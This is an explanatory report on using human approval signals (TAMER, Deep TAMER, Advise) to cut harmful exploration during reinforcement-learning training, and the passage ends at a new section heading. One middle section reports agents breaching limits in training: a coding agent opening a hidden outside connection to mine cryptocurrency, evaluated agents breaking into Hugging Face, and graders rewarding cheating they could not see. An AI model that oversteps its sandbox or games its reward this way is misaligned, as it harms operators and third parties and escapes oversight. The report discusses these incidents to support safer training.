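# Human Feedback Signals for Safer Reinforcement Learning During Training: TAMER and Related Methods

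## Learning by trial and error, and what its mistakes cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and tracking the results. The agent might play a game, steer a robot or hold a phone conversation. It usually starts out knowing little about the task, receives a number that measures its progress, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn higher numbers. Nobody has to specify the right action in advance, but the agent has to make mistakes to learn from them, and outside a simulator those mistakes can harm people or damage property.

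Exploration cost is the harm, expense or bad service caused by the actions an agent tries in order to learn. A person can help reduce it by watching the agent as it learns and signalling approval or disapproval. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, developed a well-known method of this kind, called TAMER, in the late 2000s. A TAMER agent learns to predict a trainer's approval and uses its predictions to choose actions. The next step was to use the trainer's approval together with the ordinary reward, and most of the safety questions arise when the two are combined.

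### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s, which describes its current situation, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the agent receives a number, the task reward R. One run from start to finish, such as a single game or a single phone call, is an episode.

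What the agent tries to make large is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the return:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

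Many agents find a good policy by way of action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return that follows if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its policy. Once the estimates are accurate, acting well is easy: take the action with the highest Q. Getting them accurate takes experience. SARSA, a common algorithm, corrects one estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

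Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and η is a small step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one that includes the reward just received. Q goes up a little if things went better than estimated and down if they went worse.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q could settle early on a mediocre choice and never find out that another was better. So it has to explore, and two simple rules for exploring will come up repeatedly. Under ε-greedy, the agent picks an action completely at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q. Under softmax, every action has some chance, and actions with better scores are likelier:

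P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state. The temperature τ sets how much the scores matter. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes it nearly greedy. As long as ε is above zero and the scores are finite, both rules give every action some chance of being chosen, which is harmless in a board game.

### Why the agent has to make the mistake

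The SARSA correction applies to the action the agent has just taken. The agent therefore has no evidence about an untried action, and cannot distinguish a terrible one from any other, unless it resembles an action the agent has already tried. Most practical agents compute Q from features of the situation, so a bad experience with one action also lowers the estimates for similar ones.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, say the basic obstacle to safe learning is that an agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or one like it, and suffered the consequences. Their claim concerns model-free agents, which learn values directly and build no model of how the environment works. An agent with a model can in principle foresee some disasters, but it first has to acquire that model. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026),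 in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study model-based agents and still have to assume a reasonably accurate starting model and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics the model allows. They note that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some prior knowledge.

Two common workarounds are to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator or to start it from recordings of people doing the task properly. Saunders and colleagues see limits to both. Simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An agent that starts by imitating a person will still sometimes deviate from that person's behaviour, and further reinforcement learning can reintroduce dangerous actions.

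### Poor actions and unacceptable ones

Some mistakes matter more than others. A car that drives too slowly while it learns is a nuisance, but hitting a pedestrian is a disaster, even early in training. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training. In the rest of this report, "unacceptable action" has that meaning. An action that merely earns less reward than the best one is poor, and a learner needs some freedom to take poor actions or it will not learn much.

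Suppose an agent takes bookings by phone, and once in every call it reaches a state where the caller has given a date but no time. It can ask for the time, list the free slots, repeat the date, or read out another customer's booking. Repeating the date is a poor choice because it wastes a turn, but reading out someone else's booking is unacceptable. The task reward is 1 if the call ends in a booking and 0 if it does not, and most callers who hear a stranger's details book anyway. So nothing in the task reward marks reading out another customer's booking as worse than repeating the date.

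An agent that explores by ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 has a 0.1 chance of choosing at random on each visit to the state, and one in four random choices is the unacceptable action. Random choice therefore produces that action with probability 0.025 per visit, or about 25 times in 1,000 episodes. What the agent has learned does not change this figure, because the random choice ignores Q. The chance of completing all 1,000 episodes without taking the unacceptable action is 0.975¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly one in a hundred billion.

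The figure of 25 breaches is a minimum. If the fourth action has the highest Q, the agent also picks it whenever it acts greedily, and the probability rises to 0.925. Softmax has no such fixed minimum, but it can easily do worse. When the four actions score alike, each has a probability of 0.25, which comes to 250 breaches in 1,000 calls.

Designers often shrink ε as training goes on. If ε starts at 0.1 and falls by 2% after each episode, the expected number of breaches from random draws drops from 25 to about 1.25, though there is still about a 72% chance of at least one. The agent also has far fewer opportunities to discover, for example, that listing the free slots works better than asking for a time. In this set-up, the designer can reduce these breaches only by making the agent explore less, which reduces useful experiments by the same proportion as the unacceptable one.

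### Safe at the end, or safe all along

Suppose the designer sets ε to zero after training. If asking for the time has the highest Q, the finished agent never reads out anyone's booking. The usual test measures the finished policy, so it would rate this agent perfectly safe, even though the agent exposed about 25 customers' bookings during training. Each exposure is a training violation, an unacceptable action that the agent carried out while learning, and no measurement of the final policy will reveal it.

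Research on safe reinforcement learning has often focused on making the final policy safe. A common approach adds a cost alongside the reward and looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays below a limit d. Vignola and colleagues point out that many algorithms of this type ensure safety only once learning has converged, and may exceed the limit before then. They require the expected cost to stay below d in every episode, including the first.

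Even the stricter demand can allow unacceptable actions, depending on the limit d. If the unacceptable action in the booking example has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the random draws produce an expected cost of 0.025 per episode. With a limit of 0.05, an agent whose greedy choice is harmless satisfies the constraint in every episode and still discloses 25 bookings. Saunders and colleagues require zero catastrophic actions during training, which is a different and much harder standard to meet.

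They also measured how far ordinary learning falls short of it, using three Atari video games. Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so they declared certain outcomes off limits. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. Agents that learned with no human oversight broke the rule more than ten thousand times in each game. In Pong, avoiding the forbidden zone does not improve the score, much as in the booking example. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, avoiding the forbidden outcome did improve the score, but the agents never became good enough at the game to learn that.

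### What the mistakes cost outside a game

An agent can make ten thousand errors in Pong and waste only some electricity. Early researchers on human feedback had in mind tasks where errors do more harm. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, name driving and financial investment as areas where hundreds or thousands of bad trials would be unacceptable, and remark that a car should not learn to drive by crashing into road barriers. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, list property damage, financial loss and human injury among the harms they want to reduce or eliminate.

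When a service that talks to the public makes mistakes, customers get useless or offensive answers. The nearest case Saunders and colleagues cite is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down. Tay shows how quickly a public system can do damage when nobody is watching it in real time. It is weaker evidence about exploration in reinforcement learning, because Saunders and colleagues don't link the tweets to an agent trying out actions for reward.

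Safety during training remains an obstacle as of 2026. Vignola and colleagues write that safety and the amount of experience these methods need largely confine reinforcement learning to tasks with an accurate simulator or good demonstrations. Developers of language-model agents that write and run code also train them in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments where a mistake is supposed to have no outside effect.

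That assumption failed during the training of ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but then matched the firewall's timestamps to specific training episodes in which the agent had been calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address and diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. The task prompts did not ask for any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

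The team did not learn of the problem from the training curves, which track how well the agent does its tasks. If the task reward has no term for mining cryptocurrency, it can't be used to detect when mining starts. The report explains the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. That is an interpretation of the logs, and it leaves open how much of the behaviour the agent learned during this training and how much came from its earlier training on text. Either way, the violations happened during training, wasted money on computing, and created what the team calls "clear legal and reputational exposure". According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers responded by tightening restrictions on the model.

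A reward that doesn't register an unacceptable action can also end up encouraging it. If the action helps with the task, the agent gets more reward for taking it, and the action's Q rises. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that something like this lay behind an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes Bengio as saying of the grading of earlier training runs that "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". The agent then becomes more likely to cheat again. In the booking example, this is how breaches rise from 25 to 925.

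Unsafe behavior can also delay training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in. Claude's unauthorized actions had occurred in security tests, so Anthropic's pause was meant to prevent violations in training rather than to clean up after them.

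### Two kinds of signal

The task reward can therefore fail to reflect the action that matters most. Agents also learn slowly from it. Knox and Stone illustrate this with chess, where a typical reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The reward is sparse, because nearly every move gets the same reward, and delayed, because a blunder on move 12 does not affect the reward until the game ends. The agent then has to work out which of its moves were to blame for a loss, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

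A person watching the game can object to move 12 as soon as it happens. Knox and Stone built their 2009 method on this observation. A trainer who understands the task has already thought about where an action leads, so a button press or a spoken "yes" or "no" reflects a judgment about the action's long-term effects. The signal is delayed only by the short time the trainer takes to form and express an opinion. The agent still has to match the signal to the right moment, but it only has to search the last few seconds of behaviour instead of a whole game.

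Unlike a reward function, human trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to become more demanding as the agent improved, so that the same action would earn less praise later, though they had not tested this. In 2010 they called the task reward "poor yet flawless" and human feedback "rich yet flawed", and proposed using the two together.

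Knox and Stone call the task reward "flawless" in the sense that it is correct by definition, because the reward and the rules of the environment together determine which policies count as best. The reward in the booking example is flawless in this sense, but the goal it defines does not include customers' privacy. Someone listening to the call would notice the breach at once, so human feedback, though flawed, may be the only signal with the relevant information about unacceptable actions.

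The trainer still disapproves only after the agent has acted. If the agent first reads out a stranger's booking in call 30, the objection comes too late to protect that stranger, though learning from an earlier, similar case might have prevented the mistake. The objection can protect customers in later calls, but only if it affects how the agent picks its actions, including the one choice in ten that it makes at random.

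## TAMER: learning a model of a trainer's approval

Knox and Stone designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to solve what they call the shaping problem. They took "shaping" from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, "shaping" often means adding an extra reward to the task reward, which TAMER does not do.

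### The shaping problem

An agent observes a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action in each, while a human trainer watches. The trainer understands some fixed measure of performance, such as the number of lines cleared in Tetris, and occasionally sends the agent a positive or negative number h that correlates with the trainer's assessment of what the agent has just done. The agent must learn the best possible policy, by that measure, from this information alone. According to the project page *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, the measure is fixed only so that researchers can evaluate their methods. In principle, people could train agents to do whatever they liked.

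Knox and Stone remove the task reward R from the Markov decision process, so the agent never sees the measure and the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour. In the booking example, the agent therefore has no task reward encouraging it to read out a stranger's booking, but it also has no other feedback to learn from if the trainer misses the breach or doesn't mind it.

### The algorithm, step by step

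TAMER treats the trainer's judgments as a function H(s, a), the human signal, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Nobody can look up H, so the agent learns a human-signal model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts it. In the simplest version Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the situation and the action:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

The weights start at 0. At every time step, the agent then does the following:

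1. It reads h, the feedback since the previous step. In the first experiments trainers pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval.
2. If h is not 0, it computes the prediction error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the state and action of the previous step.
3. It corrects each weight in proportion to that error: wᵢ ← wᵢ + η × error × fᵢ(s, a).
4. It observes the new state, computes Ĥ for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

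This is close to the SARSA algorithm described earlier, and Knox and Stone published a recipe for converting one into the other. The programmer replaces R with h, sets the discount factor γ and the exploration rate ε to 0, and skips the update when h = 0. With γ = 0, the value of the next action drops out of the SARSA correction. For an agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, this leaves:

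Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The recipe's suggested step size η is 0.01 or less. With steps this small and so few button presses, Ĥ may never get near the size of the trainer's judgments. It doesn't have to, because the agent only compares predictions. If Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H, both lead to the same choices.

The model has to account for the action as well as the state. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, report that a model of states alone produced no appreciable learning. To teach such a model anything useful, a trainer would have to rank every state correctly, whereas a model that includes actions only requires the trainer to rank the best action in each state above the others.

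### Why only immediate approval counts

TAMER can use a discount factor (γ) of 0 because a trainer's feedback already takes later consequences into account. An agent that added up predicted future approval would count those consequences twice. It would also face a harder learning problem, since with γ = 0 the agent only has to fit a function to labelled examples, which is ordinary supervised learning. The same setting would be a strange choice for an ordinary reinforcement learner, whose reward may come long after the action that earned it.

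Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested agents that do look ahead. They took 19 human-signal models from an earlier experiment with Mountain Car, a game in which a car must reach the top of a hill, and had agents maximise the predicted approval under various discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible score with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99.

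People praise more than they criticise. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more approval than disapproval overall. An agent that maximises the sum of future approval may therefore learn to go round in circles, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which can exceed the approval the trainer gives for finishing.

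The 19 trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and might have behaved differently towards an agent that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, recruiting people online to train a simulated robot in a small maze under one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, though each group had only seven to ten usable trainers. When they changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start without ending the episode, a discount factor of 0.99 worked well. So γ = 0 suits how people give praise in tasks that end at a goal, but other values can also work.

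It also makes work for the trainer, who cannot mark only the goal and leave the agent to find a way there. In the maze, the trainer has to communicate the right turn at each corner, which Knox and Stone describe as micromanaging the agent.

### Silence, and exploring without chance

When the trainer gives no feedback (h = 0), the original algorithm does not update Ĥ, because silence may not be a judgment of the latest action. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent is now good enough. A later version, which Knox and Stone used in the maze, updates Ĥ at every step and so treats silence as a neutral rating of 0.

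The agent also makes no random choices except to break ties. It still explores, because when the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, that action's predicted approval eventually falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries.

This makes a large difference in the booking example. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each of the four actions, all starting at 0, with η = 0.2, and breaks ties at random. An attentive trainer approves of asking for the time and of listing the free slots (h = 1), and disapproves of repeating the date and of reading out another customer's booking (h = −1). If the agent starts by repeating the date, that estimate falls to −0.2, and the agent tries one of the other three actions on its next visit to the state. Once it tries an approved action, that estimate rises to 0.2 and the agent sticks with it. There is a one in three chance that it reads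 out another customer's booking before trying either approved action, and it never does so twice. The expected number of breaches in 1,000 calls is therefore a third, compared with at least 25 for the ε-greedy agent.

That result depends on the trainer never missing a breach. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used a different rule for ties. Their wheeled robot, Nexi, repeated its previous action. At the start, when all predictions were 0, it picked an action at random and repeated it until the trainer pressed a button. If a booking agent followed that rule with a distracted trainer and happened to begin with a breach, it would commit another in every call until somebody objected.

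Greedy choice also discourages useful experiments. The booking agent settles on whichever approved action it finds first and may never try the other. Knox and Stone accept that an agent needs another rule for choosing actions if the trainer hasn't thought of some actions or can't evaluate them.

### Crediting a late button press

A Tetris piece falls slowly enough for a trainer to judge one placement before the next. In faster tasks, the agent may have taken several more actions by the time a button press arrives, so it has to work out which action the trainer was judging.

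TAMER does this with a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the trainer's response. Knox and Stone assume that each press targets a single step, and they give every recent step a credit equal to the probability that it was the target. If a step began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it, then:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₀ to x = t₁

The credits for all recent steps add up to 1. Steps less than 0.2 seconds old get none, because people can't react that fast.

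For Nexi, Knox and colleagues assumed that the delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, so f(x) is 1/0.6 in that range and 0 outside it. If an agent acts every 0.2 seconds and the trainer presses a button just as a step ends, that step covers delays from 0 to 0.2 seconds and gets no credit. Each of the three steps before it covers 0.2 seconds of the range and gets 0.2/0.6, or one third, of the credit, and older steps get none. If the trainer instead presses the button 0.1 seconds into a step, the four preceding steps get 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of the credit.

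The agent multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds up the results, and uses the sum to make a single correction to the weights. Suppose the three steps have separate weights, all at 0, each step's credit is 1/3, η is 0.3, and the trainer disapproves, so h = −1. The error is −1, and each weight changes by 0.3 × (−1) × 1/3 = −0.1. If the agent could identify the action the trainer meant, it would lower only that action's weight, by 0.3.

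Repetition corrects this, because the action that drew the negative feedback is present every time while the other actions vary. But if that action is unacceptable, each repetition is another training violation. Spreading the negative feedback over several actions can also leave the prediction for the unacceptable one too high. If its prediction is −0.1 and every alternative in that state is already at −0.2, the unacceptable action still has the highest prediction, and the agent will take it again.

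### The first experiments: Tetris and Mountain Car

In Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments, trainers watched an agent on a screen and pressed keys. They knew nothing about its features or its learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of them could not program. The agents did not use the task reward, which the researchers used only to measure performance.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game of the recorded run. Knox and Stone set this beside the published results of other learning methods:

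| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The comparison is rough, and the table and text appear to conflict on policy iteration. In the table, it learns nothing before game 100. In the text, it starts from hand-coded weights that already clear about 30 lines and reaches several thousand lines after roughly 50 games. In both versions, TAMER did much better in the first few games but much worse in the long run.

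Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. They may also have been unusually motivated, because Knox and Stone's emailed instructions to AI students and postdocs offered a choice of vodka or dinner to whoever trained the best player. In a later study by Knox and Stone with 27 trainers, eight had agents that could not clear 10 lines a game, and many of those averaged less than one. The algorithm itself could be improved, however. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* describes a revised agent that did five to ten times better, though Knox and Stone call that evidence anecdotal.

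Knox and Stone also tested the method on Mountain Car, a faster task. The car sits between two hills and is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build speed. The agent chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds, and the task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. To assign credit, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's feedback came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, and the results come from the second and third agents.

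The comparison used two versions of SARSA, one tuned to earn the most reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20. TAMER agents consistently outperformed the first. They beat the second for about five episodes before it matched them, and still had the highest total reward over all 20. Agents with the five best trainers consistently outperformed both versions of SARSA, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Programming skill did not seem to matter, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

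The total over all episodes is the most relevant figure for losses from exploration, because it includes every wasted step from the beginning. By that measure, TAMER reduced these losses. However, neither game contained an unacceptable action, so the experiments did not measure training violations.

Knox was the only trainer of Nexi, a physical robot, and taught it five ways of moving in relation to an object, such as driving up to it and stopping. The remote control had one button for approval and one for disapproval. Because the robot could do some damage, Knox and colleagues added a third button that switched off training and made the robot stay still, rather than relying on disapproval to prevent collisions. They also deliberately weakened disapproval by shrinking Nexi's predictions towards 0 in situations unlike those Knox had judged, so that a few harsh early ratings would not stop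 the robot from choosing an action altogether. This makes sense for an action like driving forward, which is right in some places and wrong in others, but with an unacceptable action, a designer would want the first harsh rating to apply as widely as possible.

Most of the failed training sessions failed because the cameras lost track of the object and the robot kept acting on its last known position. The trainer could still see the object, and so rated actions in a different situation from the one the robot had recorded. The researchers fixed this with an audible alarm.

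### Deep TAMER: learning from images

The early agents relied on small sets of features that researchers chose by hand. Such features are hard to write for a camera image or a game screen because each consists of tens of thousands of numbers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and trained it to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen. At the time, several recent deep reinforcement learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 on this game, even after days of training.

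A large network normally needs far more examples than a person can provide in a sitting, so Warnell and colleagues first trained an encoder without human feedback. It learned to compress the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers, into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the images. This training used only screens from a simulated game in which the agent acted at random. They then froze the encoder and used the trainer's feedback to train only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions. Random play is harmless in Bowling, but outside a simulator it would bring back the risks of exploration that human feedback is meant to reduce.

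The other main addition was a feedback replay buffer, which stores every button press along with the steps that might have prompted it. The original algorithm used each press only once. Deep TAMER updated the network immediately after each press, roughly every 25 steps, and also every 10 steps with examples drawn from the buffer. A 15-minute session produced around 1,000 presses, and the agent could learn from each one many times.

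Warnell and colleagues also changed how the agent uses the credits. For each pair of a recent step and a press, the network tries to reduce this loss:

loss = credit × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Each step's prediction therefore moves towards h, whereas in the original algorithm only the credit-weighted sum of the predictions had to match h. The assumed delay was also much longer, from about 0.2 to 4 seconds, so at roughly 20 steps per second, about 76 steps shared the credit for each press.

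The agents learned less well when Warnell and colleagues replaced the long delay with the bell-like delay curve from the 2009 work, which gives less than 2% of the credit to anything more than two seconds old. Trainers had tended to wait and see how many pins fell. TAMER assumes that a trainer foresees where an action leads and reacts within moments, but these trainers were judging results. If trainers did the same with a harmful action, they would object only once the harm was visible.

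Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and the original TAMER, which another nine people trained on the same images, also learned nothing useful.

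This was a striking result in 2017. It showed that a person could train an image-based agent in minutes, though only in one game with four actions. Warnell and colleagues did not test other games because human feedback was so hard to collect.

### What approval alone leaves out

Bowling is a good task for TAMER because most people can tell a good throw from a bad one, even if they can't bowl well themselves. An agent can therefore outperform its trainer, but it cannot go beyond what the trainer can judge. Knox and Stone expected the information the trainer provides to limit performance. When the Tetris trainers ran out of useful criticism, their agents stopped improving at a level thousands of times below the best automatic methods. The agents did not use the task reward, although it was available.

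TAMER also depends on the agent reaching situations where feedback is useful. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that TAMER has no systematic exploration and no planning, so an agent that behaves badly may rarely reach the states a competent one would visit. They let the trainer add what the agent should have done instead, for example "in this state, turning left would be better". Agents learned faster with this feedback, especially early in training, but the "trainer" was a program imitating human feedback. The idea is attractive for safety because an agent that has been told the right action doesn't need to try the remaining wrong ones.

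All of this assumes that a button press rates the action itself, which other researchers have questioned. Even if it does, a trainer listening to phone calls can easily object to a privacy breach but would struggle to say whether asking for a time or listing the free slots leads to more bookings. Both sound fine, and the difference might be a few percentage points that show up only over hundreds of calls. The task reward records that difference, which is why Knox and Stone combined the reward with Ĥ in 2010.

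## What people's feedback means

Suppose the booking agent repeats the date and the trainer presses the approval button, which sends the agent the number 1. The agent could treat the 1 as a reward to collect as often as possible, as a rating of repeating the date, or as a sign that repeating the date is probably the right action. The trainer may also have meant only that repeating the date is better than what the agent did in the last ten calls, when it read out other customers' bookings. Researchers have built methods on all four interpretations. An agent that uses the wrong interpretation can learn the wrong behaviour even if the trainer never presses the wrong button.

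### Feedback as reward

The simplest method is to treat the trainer's signal as extra reward. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal did this with a simulated robot. As Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the agent maximised the discounted sum of the trainer's signal h and the task reward R:

return = (R₀ + h₀) + γ(R₁ + h₁) + γ²(R₂ + h₂) + …

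The agent learned faster with the extra reward. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people used rewards both to judge what the robot had just done and, in advance, to steer its next action. An agent that credits an advance reward to its previous action learns something the trainer didn't intend. When Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to accept guidance as well as rewards, its learning improved significantly on several measures.

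Cobot, a software character in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, learned from the feedback of a whole community. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users or bringing up sports. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. It credited the feedback to its latest action and passed some of it back to earlier ones, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does with reward. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues recorded 63,123 of these actions and 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months.

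Total reward was a poor measure of whether Cobot's users were happy. Cobot's average reward fell while it was learning, which would normally mean that training had failed, yet it learned behaviour that matched the preferences of users who had clear ones. Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall partly to users getting bored and partly to satisfied users no longer giving feedback.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) argues that treating feedback as reward demands too much of trainers, because the punishment for a mistake has to outweigh all the praise for correcting it. Suppose the booking agent writes down the wrong date and gets −1, then apologises, corrects the date and confirms it, getting +1 for each step. Its total is 2, whereas it would have received only 1 for writing down the right date at the start. Each rating is sensible, but their sum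 favours the mistake. Agents that add up praise can also fall into the loops mentioned earlier.

### Feedback as a rating

TAMER avoids this problem because it compares predicted ratings instead of adding them up over time:

Ĥ(s, a) ≈ h, and action = the a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)

The trainer no longer has to keep track of past ratings, but the size of each rating now matters. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay still with many rapid button presses, which the algorithm combined into one large rating, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it with only one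 press, and it then drove forward.

Suppose the agent predicts 3 for staying and 2 for driving. It stays, and the trainer presses once, which counts as 1. With a step size η of 0.6, the prediction for staying falls to 3 + 0.6 × (1 − 3) = 1.8, below the prediction for driving. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but the agent treated the press as a sign that its estimate was too high. If the action had been stopping for a pedestrian, mild praise would have made the robot less safe.

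### Feedback as evidence about the right action

A trainer's "right" or "wrong" can also serve as evidence. Advise, an algorithm by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assumes that the trainer knows which actions are right but that each label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the agent starts with no opinion, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right:

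P(right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

Suppose the trainer is right 80% of the time, and has approved three times and disapproved once when the agent listed the free slots. Then Δ = 2, and the probability is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Another approval would raise it to about 0.98. If the trainer were right only 55% of the time, the same four labels would give a probability of about 0.60, and at 50% the agent could learn nothing from them.

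This formula allows several actions in a state to be right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer had only one in mind, so that approval of one action also counts against the others:

weight of action a = C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

If the other three booking actions have no labels, scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives listing the free slots a probability of 16/19, or about 0.84.

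To include the task reward, the agent multiplies each action's probability from feedback by its probability from task learning, then rescales the results. This makes bad actions rarer without ruling them out. Suppose the agent can only ask for the time or breach privacy by reading out a stranger's booking. The breach earns more bookings, so task learning gives it a probability of 0.9. The trainer has disapproved of the breach four times and has never rated the alternative. Under the first formula, feedback gives the breach a probability of 1/257 and the alternative 0.5. After multiplying and rescaling, the agent still commits the breach about 6.5% of the time.

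One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that counting labels turns them into values. Δ is a number, but the agent uses it to work out how confident to be and never sums it over future steps as it would a reward.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method by how much more reward it earned than ordinary learning over 300 episodes, as a share of the maximum possible. With perfect feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for adding the feedback to the task reward. When the trainer was right only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well as an agent with no trainer, while three other methods did worse in Pac-Man. But the researchers had given Advise the trainer's true reliability and had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback. When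 the trainer rated half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored highest in Frogger but third of four in Pac-Man.

Cederborg and colleagues then tried the method with 26 real people, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7 and compared average scores over 1,000 games of learning:

| Source of feedback | Smaller board | Larger board |
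|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated trainer, probably because the simulated trainer marked every winning strategy but one as wrong. This result is good evidence that people can supply useful right-or-wrong labels. But everyone rated the same recordings, so the study could not show whether their ratings would have changed as a live agent improved.

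Advise needs a count for every action in every state, which is impossible to collect when the agent never sees the same state twice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaced the counts with a neural network, which matched or outperformed the alternatives on average in simulations. People can also only label actions the agent has already taken. In Krening and Feigh's *Newtonian Action Advice* (2019), people instead told the agent what to do, which could produce more reward and less frustration than policy shaping.

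### Feedback as a comparison with the agent's habits

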